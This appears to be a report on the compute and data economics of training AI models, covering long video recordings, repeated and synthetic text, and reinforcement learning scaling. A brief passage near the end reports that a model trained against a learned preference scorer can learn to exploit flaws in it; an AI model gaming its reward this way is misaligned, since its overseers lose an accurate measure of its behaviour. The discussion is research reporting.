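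### The cost of long recordings

The 6ND rule leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the ones before it. This makes little difference for short passages. For a dense model of the usual proportions, attention increases compute by a fraction of about n/(12d), where n is the number of tokens the model processes at once and d is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token.

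A dense model with 1 trillion parameters might have a width of about 20,000, so attention would take as much compute as everything else once the model processed 240,000 tokens at once. An hour of video at 22 tokens a second is about 79,000 tokens, and attention over that many would add a third to the training compute. At 256 tokens a second, an hour is about 920,000 tokens, and training would take almost five times the compute given by 6ND. At that higher rate, one pass over the million workers' recordings in hour-long pieces would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

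Newer designs may avoid much of this. When Epoch AI measured how long finished models took to start responding, the time grew with the square of the input length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, but almost in proportion to input length for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The tests didn't measure training compute, but they suggest that long inputs don't have to require so much of it.

Developers can also cut recordings into short clips. Wu and colleagues limited their models to 4,096 tokens at a time, which would hold 16 seconds of video at 256 tokens a second. Shukor and colleagues used about 1,000 tokens, or fewer than four images. Short clips may be enough to learn how a hand grips a tool, but no short clip would show both an error an accountant made in the morning and her search for it that afternoon. The published exponents come from very short contexts, so they don't measure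 how well models learn from such long stretches of work.

### Recordings may cost more than the compute

The price of the recordings could be a bigger obstacle than the cost of training on them. Egocentric video costs 100 to 300 yuan an hour on the Chinese market, so 2 billion hours would cost about $29 billion to $86 billion.

The largest known AI data centre is the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $35 billion. Suppose the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed with 16-bit numbers. Training a 1-trillion-parameter model on the recordings once would then take roughly 39 days at 22 tokens per second of recording, or 15 months at 256. If the construction cost is spread over five years, those periods account for about $0.8 billion and $9 billion of it. Electricity and staff would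 add to this, but the total would still be well below the market price of the recordings.

An employer could collect them far more cheaply. The Chinese garment factory described earlier pays its workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear a camera. At that rate, 2 billion hours would cost about $3 billion before equipment and processing. Recording office workers' screens could cost even less, although Meta ran into other problems when it collected such recordings.

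### When compute runs short and when recordings do

The number of hours of video that a training run can use is:

hours = C / (6 × N × r × 3,600)

A 10^27 FLOP training run for a model with 1 trillion active parameters could use 180 million hours of video if each second is encoded as 256 tokens, or 2.1 billion hours at 22 tokens per second. If video received a quarter of the compute, the run could still use 45 million to 530 million hours. A developer with less video than the run could use will run out of recordings before compute.

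The next table applies the same calculation to some real and possible collections.

| Collection | Hours | FLOP at 22 tokens per second | FLOP at 256 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Human-1M | 1 million | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| JD's two-year plan | 10 million | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| A million workers for a year | 2 billion | 9.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| All online video (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2.8 billion | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^28 |

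Training on even JD's full planned collection would take at most about a ninth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A robot model with 10 billion parameters would need a hundredth of the compute shown in the table, so training it on all 10 million of JD's hours would take less compute than training Movie Gen Video did. For recorded work, the amount of data is therefore a much tighter limit than compute.

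Standard Intelligence, a small company, says that compute limits its progress. Training a 1-trillion-parameter model on its 11 million hours of screen video, or about 6.6 trillion tokens, would take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Based on the construction cost of the New Carlisle site, that much computing would cost over $30 million, a large part of the $75 million the company had just raised. A leading AI company could do the same run at that site in under two days.

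Extra compute can't easily make up for a shortage of recordings. In Khandelwal and colleagues' experiments, a second pass over the same images was worth 63% as much as training on the same number of new images. A third pass was worth 23% and a fifth only 3%. The total benefit of repeated passes never exceeded that of a single pass over about twice as many different images. For audio, the limit was about 2.8 times as much data. If video behaves like images, repeated training on JD's 10 million hours could never be worth more than one pass over about 20 million different hours.

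Google, which owns YouTube, is in the opposite position. One pass over all online video with a 1-trillion-parameter model would take 2.6 times as much compute as training Grok 4 at the lowest token rate and about 30 times as much at the highest. Google certainly could not train on all of it at full detail in 2026, so it has to choose which videos to use and how many tokens to represent them with. Other companies with access to large amounts of ordinary video face the same choice.

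Training on sensor data can take a lot of compute or relatively little, depending on how much detail the developer keeps and how large the model is. Training a 1-trillion-parameter model on a year of watch readings from a billion people, in the format used by Google's first wearable model, would take about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A 100-million-parameter model, the size at which Google's wearable models already perform well, would take about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

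Training on Waymo's 447,000 hours of driving took little compute because the models received no camera footage. If a 1-trillion-parameter model instead received ten frames a second from each of ten cameras, at 256 tokens a frame, one pass over the same hours would take about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is half the compute used to train Grok 4, and Human-1M contains more than twice as many hours.

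## Would the same compute gain more from synthetic text, repeated text or reinforcement learning?

For language and reasoning, the same compute would probably gain more from these three methods than from video, audio or sensor data. Published results suggest that training again on good text, or on rewritten versions of it, helps more than using the same compute on images or video. Reinforcement learning has probably improved mathematics and coding more than any new source of data has, although developers don't publish the figures that would settle this. The three methods are weaker for perception and physical skill.

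### How often a model can reuse text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models to study what happens when text runs short. One model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained on 178 billion tokens without repeating any.

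They fitted this formula for the value of repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. R* sets how slowly repeats lose their value, and for text it was about 15. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and trains on them four times, so R is 3. Then D′ is 10 + 150 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 37 trillion, so the model learns about as much from processing 40 trillion tokens as it would from 37 trillion fresh ones. As the number of passes grows, D′ approaches 16 times U, or 160 trillion.

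Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to images and audio, and found R* values of only 1.00 for images and 1.76 for audio. The table shows how many passes over fresh data repeated training is equivalent to.

| Passes over the same data | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.63 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 1.95 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 7.77 | 2.00 | 2.75 |
| Without limit | 16 | 2.00 | 2.76 |

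A fourth pass over text is about 85% as useful as a pass over new text, while a fourth pass over images is only about 9% as useful as a pass over new images.

Some of this gap may come from the models rather than the data. Muennighoff and colleagues used dense models, while Khandelwal and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that mixture-of-experts models overfit sooner, even on text. They compared models that used the same number of parameters for each token and trained on the same total number of tokens, but with different amounts of repetition. Dense models began to get worse at eight passes over the data and mixture-of-experts models at four. The mixture-of-experts models still performed better than the dense models up to 16 passes, but worse by 32.

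The damage depended on a model's total parameters, not on the number in use, possibly because the router decides early in training which tokens go to which expert, so each expert keeps training on the same small part of the text. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, greatly reduced the damage. With enough dropout, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even at 64 passes, but nothing Jha and colleagues tried fully matched training on fresh text.

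Epoch AI's estimate of the text supply assumes that models can reuse text. If the largest models gain less from each repeat, the real supply is smaller and text will run out sooner than forecast.

The formula also overestimates the benefit of very heavy repetition, because it leaves out the harm that extra passes can do. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that loss eventually rises with more passes. They got much better results by using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With unlimited compute, they estimate that the best combination of these methods would need about a fifth as much data as standard training to reach the same loss. They measured this with only 200 million tokens, far fewer than developers use in practice. Still,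 the approach suits a developer with plenty of compute and no more text, who might otherwise turn to video.

### Rewriting text

The simplest synthetic text is a rewrite, in which a model turns a web page into something like an encyclopedia article or a series of questions and answers. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone.

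In the same study, training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on newly written "textbooks" alone was clearly worse. A generator with 70 billion parameters produced no better training text than one with 8 billion. The baseline was unfiltered web pages, so part of the speed-up may come from cleaner text. Developers who already filter their data carefully should expect a smaller speed-up.

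*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (April 2026) also favours mixtures, but with more synthetic text. Scores rose from 13.8 without synthetic text to 16.8 when it made up 60% to 80% of the mixture. For most kinds of rewriting, increasing the generator's size beyond 1 billion parameters added almost nothing. Models still needed some original web text for common sense and variety.

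Repeatedly rewriting the same pages has limited value. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues had a model rewrite each document up to 32 times. The gain levelled off at the equivalent of 1.48 times as much original text. Splitting each document into pieces and adding a written explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised this to 1.80 times. These experiments again used 200 million tokens. The model that wrote the extra text was much larger than the one trained on it, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge.

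In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by training the generator on the same text as the final model. The generator learned to write a new document related to an existing one. A 3-billion-parameter model had 10 billion tokens of real text and enough compute to train on 200 billion. Compared with only repeating the real text, adding synthetic documents improved question answering 42% as much as 200 billion different real tokens would have. In a run five times as large, the figure was 48%, but the gain was less than one percentage point. About 9% of the synthetic documents in the larger run contained factual errors, compared with 2% of real ones.

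### Generating text and checking it

Yang and colleagues note that training on text from a stronger model can be very effective at first, but that the model being trained soon converges to the stronger model's level. The developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to use, but it can check its own model's output instead. For example, the model writes many solutions to a programming problem, software tests them, and only those that pass go into the training data. The selected solutions are better than the model's usual answers.

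In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that high-quality synthetic data might double the compute needed to train a model. Suppose a new model is trained with ten times the compute used to train the older model that writes its data. The older model can make up for the difference by reasoning step by step, which takes about ten times as much compute per answer. Under the compute-optimal rule, the older model has about a third as many parameters as the new one. If the new model has N parameters, writing each token takes about 10 × 2 × N/3.2, or 6.3N, operations, almost the same as the 6N needed to train on it. Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative, and at the time nobody had shown that the method worked for pretraining a leading model.

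Simple rewriting adds a far smaller share of compute when the model being trained is large. An 8-billion-parameter generator uses about 16 billion operations to write a token, while training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on that token takes 6 trillion. Generating the token therefore adds less than 0.3% to the training compute.

Heavy use of synthetic text could also make models worse over several generations, a problem researchers call model collapse. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it with rewritten text and some signs with synthetic textbooks, but they tested only one generation.

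### Why reinforcement learning needs less human data

In reinforcement learning on a mathematics problem, the model writes several solutions and a program checks each final answer, giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write an example solution, and the model can keep making new attempts at the same problem.

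The method still needs problems with checkable answers, and the model must already be able to solve some of them. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from them. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used about 53,000 mathematics problems to measure how the benefit grows with compute. They fitted this formula:

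R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on unseen problems, R₀ is its starting value, and A is its ceiling. C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B were 1, four times C_mid would give 80% of the possible gain and nine times would give 90%.

Their best method had a ceiling of 61%. Better training methods and larger models can raise the ceiling, and one change to numerical precision alone raised it from 52% to 61%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a formula with no ceiling fits as well as one with a ceiling over the range most researchers can afford. It also reports that forecasts for mathematics are reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit, but forecasts for coding and planning are less reliable. It would be hard to predict from either formula what a hundredfold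 increase in compute would achieve.

### What developers spend, and what they credit

There are few public figures on how developers divide their compute. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. They also say OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. A developer that started at DeepSeek's share could increase it tenfold once and still use more compute for pretraining. After a second tenfold increase, reinforcement learning would use far more compute than pretraining, unless pretraining grew too.

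No leading developer seems to have published such a split for its 2026 models, said how much of its compute goes to synthetic text or video, or said what share of its gains in mathematics and coding came from reinforcement learning. The closest evidence is Epoch AI's finding that top scores have risen more than twice as fast with reasoning models as without them. That suggests reinforcement learning contributed a lot, but the finding covers many abilities, not just mathematics and coding, and includes the benefit of letting models think for longer.

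### Whether experience will replace human data

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that the next generation of agents will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. In Silver and Sutton's view, what models can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). New theorems and inventions, by definition, aren't in that data. Silver and Sutton also expect any fixed way of producing synthetic data to fall behind the agent as it improves, while the agent's own experience gets more demanding as it attempts harder tasks.

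The best evidence that reinforcement learning can work without human data comes from games. AlphaZero learned to play at or above the level of human experts by playing only against itself. But games have exact rules and a clear winner, and generating the experience can take a great deal of compute. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute to play games as to train the network. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to use reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. If that works outside games, text and video would both matter much less. Current reasoning models are a weaker test of the idea because they are first trained on human text.

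### Text compared with images, for the same compute

Wu and colleagues' results imply that compute used on image data improves a model's language ability at most half as much as compute used on fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula implies that another pass over the same text is more than half as useful as fresh text until about the twelfth pass. A developer who mainly wants better language ability should therefore reuse good text many times before adding images.

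The crossover would come sooner for mixture-of-experts models. It would come later if much of the benefit in Wu and colleagues' study came from the words around the images. Their models also had plenty of fresh text, and images might help a model more if it had none left. Tong and colleagues found that silent video had almost no effect on text performance, so nearly any repetition of text that still helped would be better.

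Adding code has helped more than adding images. Muennighoff and colleagues found that making Python code half of the training data could double the effective amount of data, even when models were tested only on ordinary language.

If checking synthetic text doubles the compute needed for training, the text gives about half the value of fresh text for the same compute, which is no better than the best estimate for images. Rewriting existing text takes much less compute, but its benefit levels off. Developers can combine these methods, and Kim and colleagues found that rewriting brought gains on top of those from averaging several models.

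### Where the substitutes are weak

Rewriting a caption can't restore visual details that the caption left out. Reinforcement learning can help with some visual tasks, since a program can check whether the box a model draws around an object overlaps the correct one. But someone has to mark the correct box first, and the model has to recognize objects well enough to succeed sometimes. Images are the better source for perception tasks, as Han and colleagues' experiments showed.

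Robots can practise physical skills by reinforcement learning in simulation, but the simulator has to model contact and friction accurately. Practice on real robots is slow and can break things. Recordings of people have clearly improved robots' performance, so observational data is a strong option for teaching physical skills too, although video leaves out touch and force.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) says that a program mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so developers score answers with a second model trained on people's preferences. It warns that the model being trained can learn to exploit flaws in this scorer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift towards language models that grade answers against a written list of criteria, and finds that training tolerates many grading errors. Both papers can be right, because random errors may cancel out, while a model can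 learn to exploit a consistent flaw.

There is little evidence that recordings of people at work would fill this last gap. A recording of a manager rejecting a proposal doesn't show whether that was a good decision. The screen-recording studies tested how well agents operate software, not how good their judgement is.

Recordings may be more useful for getting reinforcement learning started, as they were in OpenAI's Minecraft experiment. A model that never completes a task by chance may need to watch people do it before it can learn from practice.
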